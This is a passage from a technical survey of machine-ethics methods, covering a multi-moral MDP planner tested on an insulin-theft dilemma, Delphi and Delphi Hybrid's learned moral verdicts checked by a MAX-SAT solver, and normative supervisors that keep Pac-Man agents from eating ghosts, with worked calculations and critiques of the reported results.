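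Even at equal rank, the ban on stealing outweighs a near-certain risk of Hal's death. Stealing is certain to break the ban, so it scores at least 1.0 whatever happens to him. If waiting gave him only a 1% chance of survival, waiting would score 0.99 and still be chosen. The choice would be the same if a thousand people needed the insulin, because an attack has no strength. Hansson's rule includes strength as the degree f(a, v), but the machine version loses it by turning every complaint into a yes or a no.

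### The Multi-Moral MDP and its planner

An ordinary MDP has one reward function. Kolker and colleagues replace it with several moral theories in what they call a Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process, which has eight parts:

⟨S, A, P, s₀, H, M, C, L⟩

S, A and P are the usual states, actions and transition probabilities. The process starts in s₀ and stops after H steps. M is the set of moral theories, and L gives their ranks. C is a set of moral considerations, the kinds of information the theories use.

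Each consideration has its own rule for combining outcomes. Utilities combine as a probability-weighted sum, as in the expected values above. Theft is either true or false, and a policy counts as stealing if any of its possible outcomes includes a theft. Since theft doesn't need a numerical value, nobody has to decide how many thefts are as bad as one death.

The planner first searches forward from s₀ for policies that no other policy dominates. One policy dominates another if it is better on at least one consideration and no worse on the rest. The search discards dominated policies as it goes and uses rough estimates of future worth to decide which states to explore. The planner then lists every possible history of each remaining policy, runs the argument procedure on them and picks the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

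It never considers policies that choose at random, partly because Kolker and colleagues think randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. This rules out tossing a coin, which might have helped Winfield's rescue robot when it dithered.

A planner could also neglect its ordinary task to keep doing good. Kolker and colleagues imagine a system that manages a company's investments and gives to charity until the company is bankrupt. To prevent this, they add goals, a cost for every step and a budget. The planner discards any policy whose expected cost exceeds the budget, and if several policies tie for the lowest non-acceptability, it chooses the one with the lowest expected cost. Policies can also depend on the time, so the system can give for a few rounds and then return to its work. If they depended only on the situation, the system would have to give every time or not at all.

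### The larger experiment

Kolker and colleagues divided their experiment's 200 minutes into ten-minute steps. Without insulin, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying at each step, and Carla has a 0.1 chance. Hal has a 0.2 chance of being arrested on the way to Carla's house, which forces him to wait. He can leave money while searching the house, and a large sum has a 0.7 chance of covering the cost of the insulin. The experiment now treats Hal's survival and Carla's survival as separate moral theories.

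| Theories | Choice | Hal's utility | Carla's utility | Non-acceptability | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.109 | 44.5 |
| Carla first, then Hal | Wait | −10.21 | 0 | 0 | 44.7 |
| Hal first, then Carla | Steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0 | 44.0 |
| Hal, Carla and no stealing, all equal | Steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.237 | 59.2 |
| Hal and no stealing without payment, then Carla | Steal, leave the large sum | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.147 | 57.7 |
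| Carla, with a budget | Compromise | – | −0.77 | 0 | 43.6 |
| Carla and no stealing, with a budget | Compromise | – | −0.77 | 0 | 58.0 |

Hal now steals even when the ban on stealing has equal rank, the opposite of the answer in the two-hour version. The reason lies in the probabilities. To get the insulin, Hal apparently has to survive two steps and avoid arrest, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128. The gap between his two utilities, 1.28, is exactly ten times that. If he succeeds, Carla faces 18 more steps without insulin, and the chance that she dies is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 0.85. The published scores then follow:

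- With Hal and Carla equal, the theft is open to attack only where Carla dies: 0.128 × 0.85 = 0.109.
- The ban adds every outcome in which Hal steals: 0.109 + 0.128 = 0.237.
- With payment, only thefts that the money fails to cover break the rule: 0.109 + 0.3 × 0.128 = 0.147.

So the program seems to count an outcome once for every theory it violates, which is neither the formula nor a plain sum over the outcomes under attack. (The 0.147 also looks like a score for equal ranks. If Carla's theory had really ranked below Hal's, her 0.109 should have dropped out.)

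Kolker and colleagues instead suggest that the 0.109 probably comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin but dies anyway. But under the second critical question, the policy should not be faulted for those outcomes, because no other policy gives Hal better odds.

They also say that the choice to steal matches intuition, since Hal's life is at greater risk than Carla's. But the ban has little effect on the choice because Hal usually dies or gets arrested before he can break it. If he were certain to reach the insulin in time, stealing would score about 1.85 (1.0 for the theft and 0.85 for Carla) and waiting about 1.0, so the planner would prefer that he wait. The planner therefore treats a theft that always saves Hal as less acceptable than one that saves him about one time in eight, which is hard to reconcile with any intuition about the case.

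The zero in the last row is misleading too. It means that no available alternative did better on any theory that counted, but Hal may still have broken the rules. The only law-abiding policy, waiting at home, never reaches the goal and exceeds the budget of 18.5 steps, so the planner had excluded it before the arguments began. Every remaining policy involves some chance of theft, so none could be used to raise an objection based on the law.

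The run times, averaged over five runs on a laptop, are short because the problem is tiny. It has 286 combinations of state and time, and the search still had to visit 243 of them, or 271 when it also had a budget. Kolker and colleagues expect time and memory to grow exponentially, because a policy can have exponentially many histories and the procedure compares all of them. They recommend the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

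### Other ways to settle Hal's case

Expected utility requires a number for how bad the theft is. In the two-hour version, stealing is better by 3.4, so Hal should steal if a theft is less than about a third as bad as a death. The number assigned to the theft is hard to defend, but it makes the choice depend on the stakes, so the case for stealing would grow stronger if waiting became more dangerous or more lives depended on the insulin. Expected utility may also give implausible weight to tiny probabilities of astronomically good or bad outcomes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Ranked theories can do the same on a smaller scale, since if Hal is ranked first, any chance of saving him justifies any risk to Carla.

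A second approach is the Ethically Compliant Autonomous System, which considers only policies that satisfy a moral principle. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, write its aim as follows, where V(π) is the value of policy π for the task and ρ is the principle:

maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π)

Each of the three principles is a simplified version of a theory in moral philosophy. The first forbids any chance of entering certain states, the second caps the expected total penalty for neglected duties, and the third allows only actions that a moral exemplar has taken in the same state. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can then find the best policy.

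In simulated drives across a small city, they measured how much task value was lost by following each principle. On one route, a ban on speeding reduced task value by 14.6%, and also banning normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic raised the loss to 21.1%. Raising the cap on total penalties from 3 to 9 cut the loss on that route from 16.1% to 7.9%. On another route, copying a cautious driver who also avoided highways and crowded places reduced task value by 94.4%.

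They also asked seven planning and robotics experts to implement the same moral requirements in two ways. When the experts changed the reward function, most of their policies broke the requirements or were needlessly slow. When they wrote the duties and penalties separately, every policy was correct, and the work took 24 minutes on average instead of 45. The sample was small, and the task may have favoured the second method because the requirements allowed one minor violation "in expectation", which is almost word for word a cap on expected penalties.

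For Hal, such a system would wait if its principle forbade theft. If it also had to keep the expected number of deaths below 0.6, no policy would qualify, because waiting has 0.84 expected deaths and stealing, which has 0.5, is forbidden. Svegliato and colleagues say that developers should then reconsider the moral requirements. This advice is good before deployment but doesn't help an agent that has to act now. Kolker and colleagues' planner returns the least objectionable policy whenever at least one policy can reach the goal within budget.

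### Voting by credence

Ranks can't represent 70% confidence in a theory. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) instead uses credences, which are degrees of belief in each theory that add up to 1. The simplest method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is how good an option is according to a theory, and the expected value weights each theory's score by its credence. Because the theories share no common scale, the choice can depend on the number assigned to a theft. With equal credence in utilitarianism and the ban, Hal steals if a theft counts as −1 and waits if it counts as −100.

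Ecoffet and Lehman therefore treat the theories as voters whose influence should depend only on credence. In their first scheme, Nash voting, each theory gets the same budget of votes for an episode. At every step, a separate learner for each theory votes for or against each action, trying to get the best results for that theory over the whole episode. Each vote uses up some of the theory's budget and is weighted by the theory's credence. This encourages tactical voting. A learner may use its whole budget on an action its theory only slightly prefers, so a compromise that is no theory's first choice can't win. A learner whose theory has little at stake in an episode also has no reason to withhold votes.

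Their second scheme, variance voting, takes the votes directly from each theory's estimates of future choiceworthiness, after putting them on a similar scale:

π(s) = the action a with the highest sum over i of Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected total choiceworthiness, under that theory, after action a in state s. μᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ over the available actions, and σᵢ measures the typical spread of the scores around that average across the states the agent encounters. Because σᵢ is an average over many states, a theory has more influence in states where its scores differ more between actions.

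If Hal makes a single choice between two policies, that advantage disappears. The utilitarian scores of −8.4 and −5 become −1 and +1, and the ban's scores become +1 and −1 whatever number the theft was given. Hal then follows whichever theory has the higher credence. This rule is at least easy to explain, and a small shift in credence can change the answer. In the argument procedure, the ban's built-in advantage prevents that. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents with both schemes, but only in small grid worlds based on trolley problems, and they often struggled to get Nash voting to stabilize.

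They also assume fixed credences. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credences should change with the situation. In their example, a small firefighting robot is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient in the right-hand room or a stock of insulin in the left-hand room. The insulin may save many lives if the blockade lasts, but the robot has neither the time nor the computing power to predict this well. Szabo and Modgil would therefore lower the credence in utilitarianism when the robot evaluates the left-hand room and leave it unchanged for the right-hand room.

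This can produce a strange result. Take some invented scores:

| | Utilitarian score | Rule-based score | Credence in utilitarianism | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | 10 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 |
| Right room | 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5 |

Both theories favour the left room, but the robot goes right. This violates the weak Pareto principle, under which an option that every theory ranks above another should also rank above it overall. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods violates the principle once credences vary by action. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined data, and they don't think the violation is necessarily a fault.

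Adjusting the robot's credences in the moral theories seems to be the wrong way to handle its doubts about the blockade, because those doubts are about outcomes. The robot could instead assign a higher probability to the blockade ending, which would lower the utilitarian score for the left room without changing the credences. The proposal is formal and doesn't include an experiment.

### What the planner takes as given

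Hal's planner needs every transition probability in advance, and it treats a guess of 0.6 the same as a measured 0.6. Hansson's original procedure was less strict about requiring probabilities, and the 2023 program also accepted verbal estimates such as "almost certain", which it translated into ranges. Hansson thinks that doubt about a probability should widen the range of permissible choices. A doctor with solid evidence that one drug works 80% of the time and another 70% should prescribe the first, but if both figures are uncertain, she has more freedom to choose.

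The planner also assesses each history only from its end, although thefts along the way still count because it carries them forward. Kolker and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that a final assessment could overlook unhappiness that an agent causes and then compensates for before the end. Hansson wants the whole course of events assessed, including who exposes whom to a risk. In the two-hour version, stealing exposes Carla, without her consent, to a 25% chance of dying, and the utilitarian sum counts her death the same as Hal's.

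A robot facing a real Hal would need a learned model to supply most of this. The model would have to recognise from raw input that Hal is in danger and that the vial in Carla's fridge is insulin, list each action's possible outcomes, and estimate their probabilities. It might also have to decide whether taking the vial counts as stealing if Carla once told Hal to help himself. Mistakes in the learned probabilities could be especially troublesome because attacks switch direction when two expected utilities cross. Suppose that utilitarianism ranks first and the model's estimate for stealing falls from −8.3 to −8.5, just below the −8.4 for waiting. Waiting's non-acceptability then drops from 0.84 to 0, while stealing's jumps from 0 to at least 1.0, so a near tie looks like a clear verdict whichever action has the higher expected utility.

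## Delphi Hybrid: checking learned moral judgements against explicit rules

Hal's planner had no learned part, so people had to write down every outcome, probability and moral theory for it. Delphi Hybrid instead starts with Delphi, a language model that returns a moral verdict on almost any short description of behaviour. A symbolic reasoner can then overrule that verdict if it conflicts with explicit rules or with Delphi's own verdicts on related descriptions. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested Delphi and Delphi Hybrid only on written descriptions.

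### What Delphi learned from the crowd

Jiang and colleagues built Delphi by training an existing language model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. The judgements came from crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Given the description "helping a friend spread fake news", Delphi returns "it's bad". It also classifies each description as good, bad, or neutral, meaning the choice is up to the individual.

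The collection draws on far fewer than 1.7 million separate opinions. Its largest source held about 292,000 rules of thumb, for instance that running the blender at 5am is rude. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) turned these into more than 970,000 examples, partly by pairing the same action with different amounts of context and by rewriting statements as questions.

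Delphi handles changes of context fairly well. It judges killing a bear "wrong", killing a bear to save a child "okay", and killing a bear to please a child "wrong". On 1,000 held-out examples from the Norm Bank, its answers agreed with crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4. The comparison favoured Delphi, which had trained on more than a million examples from the same collection, while the other two had to predict its annotators' judgements without that training. With some examples in its prompt, GPT-3 reached 82.8%. Both GPT models are now several generations old, so these comparisons are dated. Researchers now pair far newer language models with solvers, as in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), where a model turns moral dilemmas into logical constraints.

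Delphi made some mistakes that people rarely make. It returned "wrong" for "performing genocide" but "okay" for "performing genocide if it creates jobs". It also rated torturing a cat in secret as "cruel" but torturing a cat "if others don't see it" as "okay". *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) cites both examples as a failure to identify what matters morally in a sentence.

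Other mistakes look like prejudice. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi got 1.3% of them wrong overall, and about 6% wrong for identities defined by wealth or class. When they changed "have" to "should have", the overall error rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the original errors may therefore come from ambiguous wording, because "people from North Korea have the right to…" can be read as a claim about the law there or as a moral claim.

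The researchers tried two remedies, Delphi+ and the hybrid. Delphi+ is the same kind of model with more training data. Visitors to Delphi's public website had typed in millions of questions, and the researchers paid people to correct Delphi's answers to about 78,000 of them, many about race, gender or other identities. Error rates on the rights test fell to 0.7% and 0.1%. But Delphi+ is still a single learned model, with no rule that a person could read or change.

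### Turning one verdict into many

Delphi Hybrid doesn't rely on a single answer from Delphi. It collects many verdicts on the same event, looks for conflicts among them and discards the ones that fit worst. For an event such as "shooting a bear to save your child", it works as follows:

1. A parser splits the sentence into parts, here "shooting a bear" and "save your child". GPT-3 writes paraphrases, such as "defending your child by shooting a bear", and a filter removes those that change the meaning.
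2. Delphi gives a verdict on the original sentence, on each part and on each paraphrase.
3. COMET, a second learned model, infers what probably surrounds the event: what the person wanted, what happens next, how others see the person. For "kills a bear", its inferences include that the person wanted to protect themselves and needed to have a gun.
4. The program counts morally important terms in these inferences and applies written rules to the counts. Each rule produces a further verdict.
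5. It links any two verdicts that break a logical constraint.
6. A solver finds the most consistent set of verdicts, and a majority vote within that set gives the final answer.

The rules in step 4 come from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to describe the moral system that most thoughtful people already use. Jiang and colleagues implemented ten of his principles, including those against killing, causing pain, disabling and deceiving. Under one resulting rule, an event is probably neutral if the inferences point more strongly to protecting life than to killing, since saving a life may justify the killing. They chose Gert's principles to show that the method works, and say other sets of rules would also work.

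Step 5 uses three constraints. Two verdicts should match if they express the same moral concept (identity) or if one implies the other (entailment). Two verdicts can't both hold if they are fundamentally in tension (contradiction).

The rules are readable, but whether a rule applies depends on COMET's inferences about an event. If none of them contains a term for killing, the rule "do not kill" does not apply. This is the same grounding problem as before, except that the input is a sentence instead of a camera image. The system also considers consequences only through these inferences, and it handles their uncertainty crudely. COMET generates five candidate inferences for each of eleven types of relation, and the rules then use the number of morally important terms in them, without multiplying any harm by its probability. An unlikely harm could therefore count as much as a certain one if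 it appears as often in the inferences.

### Solving a small graph by hand

The solver treats step 6 as a MAX-SAT problem, short for maximum satisfiability. In such a problem, a list of conditions can't all be true together, and the task is to satisfy as many as possible, or those with the greatest total weight. Jiang and colleagues write it like this:

maximise the sum of wᵢxᵢ over all verdicts + the sum of xᵢⱼ over all conflicting pairs

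where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the solver keeps verdict i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ is the verdict's weight. The term xᵢⱼ can be 1 only if the solver drops at least one of the two conflicting verdicts. Each verdict kept adds its weight to the score, and each conflict resolved adds one point. Delphi's verdicts on the original sentence and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, while its verdicts on the parts and the verdicts from rules have a weight of 1.

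Take the genocide sentence. Delphi really did return verdicts A and C below, and the others are invented.

| | Description | Source | Verdict | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Performing genocide if it creates jobs | Delphi, original | Okay | 3 |
| B | Committing genocide to create jobs | Delphi, paraphrase | Wrong | 3 |
| C | Performing genocide | Delphi, part | Wrong | 1 |
| D | It creates jobs | Delphi, part | Good | 1 |
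| E | The whole sentence | Rule: do not kill | Wrong | 1 |
| F | "Performing genocide" | Rule: do not kill | Wrong | 1 |

Suppose that A conflicts with B, C, E and F. D conflicts with nothing, because creating jobs can be good even though genocide is wrong. The main options are:

- Keep everything: the weights add up to 10 and no conflict is resolved, so the score is 10.
- Drop A: the remaining weights add up to 7 and all four conflicts are resolved, so the score is 11.
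- Drop B, C, E and F: the remaining weights add up to 4, plus the same four conflicts, so the score is 8.

Dropping A is best. The final vote is four for "wrong" and one for "good", so the system returns "wrong" and corrects Delphi's mistake. The solver always drops a verdict if the number of conflicts between it and the kept verdicts is greater than its weight.

Suppose Delphi makes the same mistake on the paraphrase, so B is also "okay". A and B each conflict with C, E and F, making six conflicts. Dropping A and B scores 4 + 6 = 10, while dropping C, E and F scores 7 + 6 = 13. The solver therefore discards both applications of "do not kill", along with Delphi's correct verdict on genocide itself, and the system approves. The remaining verdicts are consistent with one another. It would take seven opposing verdicts of weight 1, instead of three, to make the solver drop A and B.

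So "do not kill" is evidence here that Delphi's learned judgement can outweigh, which makes it much weaker than the ban on stealing in Hal's planner. A rule that fires by mistake therefore does less damage, but nobody can rely on a rule being followed just because it is in the system.

A designer could add the missing votes by writing more versions of the same rule. Jiang and colleagues give each principle several versions, which apply to the whole event or to one of its parts. In their example, "mass genocide for greater good", three principles each produce two negative verdicts, and the system's answer is negative. But the number of versions acts as a second, hidden weight. Kolker and colleagues' attack formula had a similar weakness, because its result depended on how finely the programmer divided the outcomes.

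### A gain on hard cases and a loss on ordinary ones

To test the hybrid, Jiang and colleagues collected morally charged questions from visitors to Delphi's website, choosing topics that were difficult for Delphi. Five people judged each question, and the majority view counted as the correct answer. Good and neutral counted as one class, so the systems only had to separate bad acts from the rest. The hybrid scored 3.7 percentage points higher than Delphi on these adversarial cases, but 2.0 points lower on a sample of ordinary cases from the Norm Bank.

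Jiang and colleagues consider this a good exchange, since more readable systems are often less accurate. But the hybrid makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 35% of the questions resemble the hard cases in the adversarial set (2.0 ÷ 5.7). That threshold counts every mistake equally, and mistakes about genocide are presumably worse than mistakes about blenders, which favors the hybrid.

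The gain is also somewhat hard to interpret. Because the researchers chose topics on which Delphi did badly, a system that merely made its mistakes on other topics would have looked better on this set. And they compared Delphi only with the complete hybrid, so the result doesn't separate the effect of Gert's rules from the effect of asking Delphi the same question in several ways. In the worked example, dropping A would score no better than keeping everything if the paraphrase, B, were left out.

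### What the graph lets a person see and change

Someone who disagrees with an "okay" from Delphi alone has only the answer to examine. The hybrid also provides the graph, which shows the discarded verdicts, the verdicts they conflicted with and the rules behind them. In the genocide example, a user could see that Delphi's answer to the original sentence differed from the other verdicts. They could then rewrite or add a rule, or change a weight. In the second version of the example, where Delphi got both sentences wrong, lowering the weight of its verdicts on full sentences from 3 to 1 would make the system drop A and B and return "wrong". Raising the weight of "do not kill" by any amount would not help, because the solver would still keep A and B, which together with D would win the final vote.

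Jiang and colleagues add that the graph itself can be the output when nobody needs a single answer. This seems the better use for disputed questions, because the graph shows disagreement that the final vote leaves out.

The graph can show that the system dropped "okay" because it conflicted with four other verdicts, but it can't show why Delphi returned "okay". Each of Delphi's verdicts still comes from a neural network with 11 billion parameters, as does the three-point weight that each full sentence carries.

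### The case against crowd-sourced morality

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to any attempt to learn moral judgements from text. They were writing about the first version of Delphi, but most of their argument applies to the hybrid too. A crowd's average guess of an ox's weight can be very accurate, and anyone can check it with a scale. Moral judgements can't be checked by measurement, and majorities have been badly wrong about moral questions. In parts of Europe, for instance, most people hold hostile views of Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could learn to repeat that hostility. Talat and colleagues conclude that such a model is unsafe however accurate it becomes.

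Jiang and colleagues answer that Delphi only describes what people think. They released the Norm Bank without endorsing the judgements in it, and they say that Delphi isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions. But Talat and colleagues argue that a system that outputs "it's wrong" is making a moral judgement, whatever its makers intended. The reply is also hard to reconcile with some of Delphi's uses, in which its predictions of people's opinions served as a standard of conduct. Jiang and colleagues used it to pick the most morally positive sentences for a story generator, and other researchers used it to steer agents in text-based games away from harmful actions.

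The philosopher John Rawls, whose work inspired Delphi, first proposed looking for patterns in people's judgements about cases, and later argued that general principles should also correct those judgements. In the hybrid, Gert's rules were meant to serve as those principles. But the test counts the majority view of five annotators as correct, so the hybrid would lose a point if a rule corrected a prejudice that most of them shared. The human-rights test uses a standard independent of crowd opinion, so it would have been a better check on the rules, but Jiang and colleagues report it for Delphi and Delphi+ rather than for the hybrid.

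Schuster and Kilov consider but reject a respectable argument for trusting crowds, which is based on Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem says that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. For example, if five people each have a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right about 68% of the time. But if a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 32% of the time, and adding more people makes it worse. With blurred photographs of faces, engineers can check some answers to find out which case applies, but Schuster and Kilov see no comparable check for disputed moral questions. They also don't think crowd-sourcing has the authority of a vote, because the crowdworkers never debate a policy and can't know what policy their answers will produce.

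Their argument concerns controversial questions, however, and whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs isn't controversial. Almost everyone's considered judgement agrees with the rule in cases like that, and a program that catches such mistakes is useful even if it has no authority on abortion or eating meat. Relatedly, Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that moral systems around the world have important similarities.

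Combining people's judgements also involves moral choices, as Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, though they don't discuss Delphi. Someone has to decide whose judgements count, how to represent them and how to combine them, and these decisions need a moral defence as much as any explicit theory does. In Delphi Hybrid, they include the choice of Gert's rules, the number of versions of each rule and the weights of 3, 1 and 1. The hybrid does better than Delphi here because anyone can read the weights and object to them. But Jiang and colleagues chose the weights that worked best on development data, which is a technical rather than a moral reason for counting Delphi's opinion of a sentence three times as much as a rule against killing.

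The annotators whose judgements Delphi learned from were mostly educated white people in the United States. Delphi has learned some differences between cultures, such as that a kiss on the cheek is a normal greeting in France but rude in Vietnam. Yet it returns "it is normal" for eating with the left hand in India, where many people find it offensive. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for data from more of the world. Talat and colleagues doubt that this can work for a system that must return one verdict, because more diverse annotators will contradict each other more often. Checking against Gert's rules wouldn't correct the left-hand mistake, because eating with the wrong hand doesn't kill, hurt or deceive anyone.

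### Judging a sentence instead of a situation

Whoever describes an act to Delphi Hybrid has already decided much of what matters morally. Someone who writes "Killing a bear to save a child" has established that a child is in danger and that killing the bear is meant to help, and has judged nothing else about the scene worth mentioning. Hal's planner had to compare waiting with stealing, but Delphi Hybrid judges one description at a time, so it could find fault with an act even if every alternative were worse. Judgements about text may also be a poor guide to judgements about real events. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper.

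To use Delphi Hybrid, the delivery robot at the kerb would need another component to describe each possible action in words. "Entering a cycle lane" and "entering a cycle lane to avoid hitting a child" could describe the same movement but get opposite verdicts. If the camera missed the child, the robot would submit the first description, and neither Gert's rules nor the solver could supply the missing information.

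## Pac-Man and the taxi: agents that learn under a system of norms

Unlike Delphi Hybrid, which never had to act on its judgments, an agent trained by reinforcement learning acts constantly, and its rewards usually have nothing to do with ethics. A normative supervisor is one way to keep such an agent within a set of norms while it does its task. Researchers have tested these supervisors only in small simulated worlds, mostly versions of Pac-Man and of a taxi on a grid.

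### Vegan Pac-Man

In the arcade game, Pac-Man moves through a maze, eating food pellets and avoiding ghosts. After he eats a power pellet, the ghosts become scared for a while and he can eat them. He gains 10 points for each food pellet, 200 for each ghost and 500 for a win, and loses 500 for a defeat and 1 for every step. In the "vegan" version, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. This lowers the highest possible score in the usual test maze from 2,170 to 1,370, so an agent that only pursues points has good reason to break the norm.

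The original supervisor, from 2021, works alongside a Pac-Man agent that has already learned to play for points. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a cycle that repeats at every step:

1. A translator turns the state of the game into facts, such as where the ghosts are and whether they are scared.
2. A theorem prover, which is a program that derives conclusions from facts and rules, works out which moves are forbidden.
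3. The supervisor removes those moves from the list of possible moves.
4. The learned model picks the remaining move with the highest expected score.

Grounding is easy here because the game supplies exact coordinates. The rules look like this, slightly simplified:

- Rule 1: ⇒ O(¬eat ghost)
- Rule 2: Pac-Man at (2,3), ghost at (2,4) → ghost in northern range
- Rule 3: ghost scared, ghost in northern range, O(¬eat ghost) ⇒ O(¬go north)

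A double arrow marks a defeasible rule, and a single arrow marks a strict one, which has no exceptions. Rule 1 has nothing before the arrow because it always applies. Rules 2 and 3 connect the ban on eating ghosts to actions Pac-Man can take. A ghost is in northern range if it is at most one step from the cell north of Pac-Man. With the scared ghost at (2,4), the supervisor forbids going north. It also forbids standing still, because the ghost could walk into him. Pac-Man can still go south, east or west.

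Ghosts move at random, so a ghost in range may well move away. The supervisor forbids any move that could reasonably lead to eating a ghost, however likely the ghost is to move away. A probabilistic shield would take that likelihood into account.

These rules belong to defeasible deontic logic, which was designed for norms with exceptions. A conclusion holds if at least one applicable rule supports it and every rule for the opposite conclusion either does not apply or loses to a stronger rule. The logic also has "defeaters", which can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. Designers use them for permissions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a driver who must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. The permission defeats the prohibition without obliging the driver to turn right. Someone has to write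 down which rule is stronger, although some other agents learn such priorities from feedback on cases.

### When every move breaks a norm

Suppose that Pac-Man is in a narrow corridor with one scared ghost directly to the north and another directly to the south. Every move is now forbidden. The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil by giving each move a score:

score = number of norms applied − number of norms defeated

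A move "defeats" a norm here if it goes against that norm. Going north defeats one prohibition and going south defeats another, but standing still defeats both, since either ghost could walk into Pac-Man. The supervisor therefore rules out standing still and lets the learned model choose between north and south.

The score counts all norms equally, so it ranks one grave violation as better than two trivial ones. It also depends on how the designer writes the norms. Splitting one prohibition into three would make breaking it count as three violations, much as the number of versions of a rule acted as a hidden weight in Delphi Hybrid.

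Pac-Man can also eat a ghost without warning from the supervisor. If he and a ghost reach a power pellet at the same moment, he eats the pellet, which makes the ghost scared, and then eats the ghost. The supervisor checks the move before the ghost becomes scared, so no rule applies.

### Teaching the agent to comply

A filter that checks only the next move can let an agent reach a situation where it has to break a norm. It can also waste time. Neufeld imagines an automated vehicle on a road that leads through private land. If the filter intervenes only at the gate, the vehicle must turn round, when it could have taken another route from the start.

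Neufeld's answer is to use the theorem prover during training. Whenever it derives that the agent's action was forbidden, the agent receives a penalty of −1, which it records separately from its game points. The agent then learns two estimates for each action a in each state s:

- Q_R(s, a), the points it can expect from then on.
- Q_V(s, a), the penalties it can expect from then on.

The agent can combine Q_V and Q_R lexicographically, by keeping the actions with the best Q_V and choosing the one with the best Q_R among them. It can also multiply Q_V by a weight and add the result to Q_R. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies count as ethical, meaning those with the best possible Q_V. Doubling the penalty doubles every policy's total penalty, so the ranking stays the same. The designer therefore doesn't have to tune the penalty, but still has to find a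 suitable weight for the weighted sum. If full compliance is possible, a large enough weight will always put compliance first.

### Duties that arise from breaking another duty

Some norms say what to do once someone has broken a norm. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations, and simple deontic logics handle them badly. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, discuss a well-known example about a holiday cottage:

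1. There must be no fence.
2. If there is a fence, it must be white.
3. If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

If the owner of an inland cottage puts up a fence anyway, then by the second norm a white fence is obligatory. In standard deontic logic, if p implies q, then O(p) implies O(q). A white fence is a fence, so a fence is obligatory. But the first norm forbids a fence, which leads to a contradiction, as it did for the robot at the kerb.

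Turning the second norm into an exception, "no fence unless it is white", avoids the contradiction but changes the meaning, because an owner with a white fence would then have done nothing wrong. Under the original norms, a white fence is still a violation, though a less serious one than a brown fence.

Neufeld's penalties have a related problem. Suppose that a vehicle must stop, and that if it doesn't stop, it must at least drive slowly. It can do only one of three things: stop, drive slowly or drive fast. Because it must stop, the theorem prover concludes that driving slowly and driving fast are both forbidden, and both get the same penalty. The penalties therefore don't favor driving slowly over driving fast.

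Hatschka and colleagues rebuilt the supervisor with answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and a solver finds sets of conclusions that satisfy them. They write norms as weak constraints, which the solver may violate for a penalty. Each constraint has a level and a weight, and the solver minimises the total penalty at the highest level before moving to the next. In the cottage example, a penalty applies if an inland fence exists and the solver does not conclude that it must be white. The program keeps only some principles of standard deontic logic, so the contradiction does not arise. Levels also let designers make one norm outweigh any number of others, which the original lesser-evil score could not express.

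Penalties can also handle these duties. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapts a technique from safe reinforcement learning so that the agent minimises penalties for violations. Its case studies cover contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and duties that depend on time.

### Ghosts eaten and points scored

The table gives results for vegan Pac-Man in a large maze with two ghosts. Each row comes from 1,000 test games. The first, third, fifth and sixth rows come from Neufeld, and the other two come from Hatschka and colleagues' comparison.

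| Version | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1,669 |
| Original supervisor | 90.7% | 1,210 | 43 |
| Original supervisor, Neufeld's test | 91.1% | 1,216 | 43 |
| Answer-set supervisor | 91.2% | 1,217 | 31 |
| Trained on compliance, weighted sum | 91.9% | 1,228 | 34 |
| Trained on compliance, plus supervisor | 90.4% | 1,204 | 21 |

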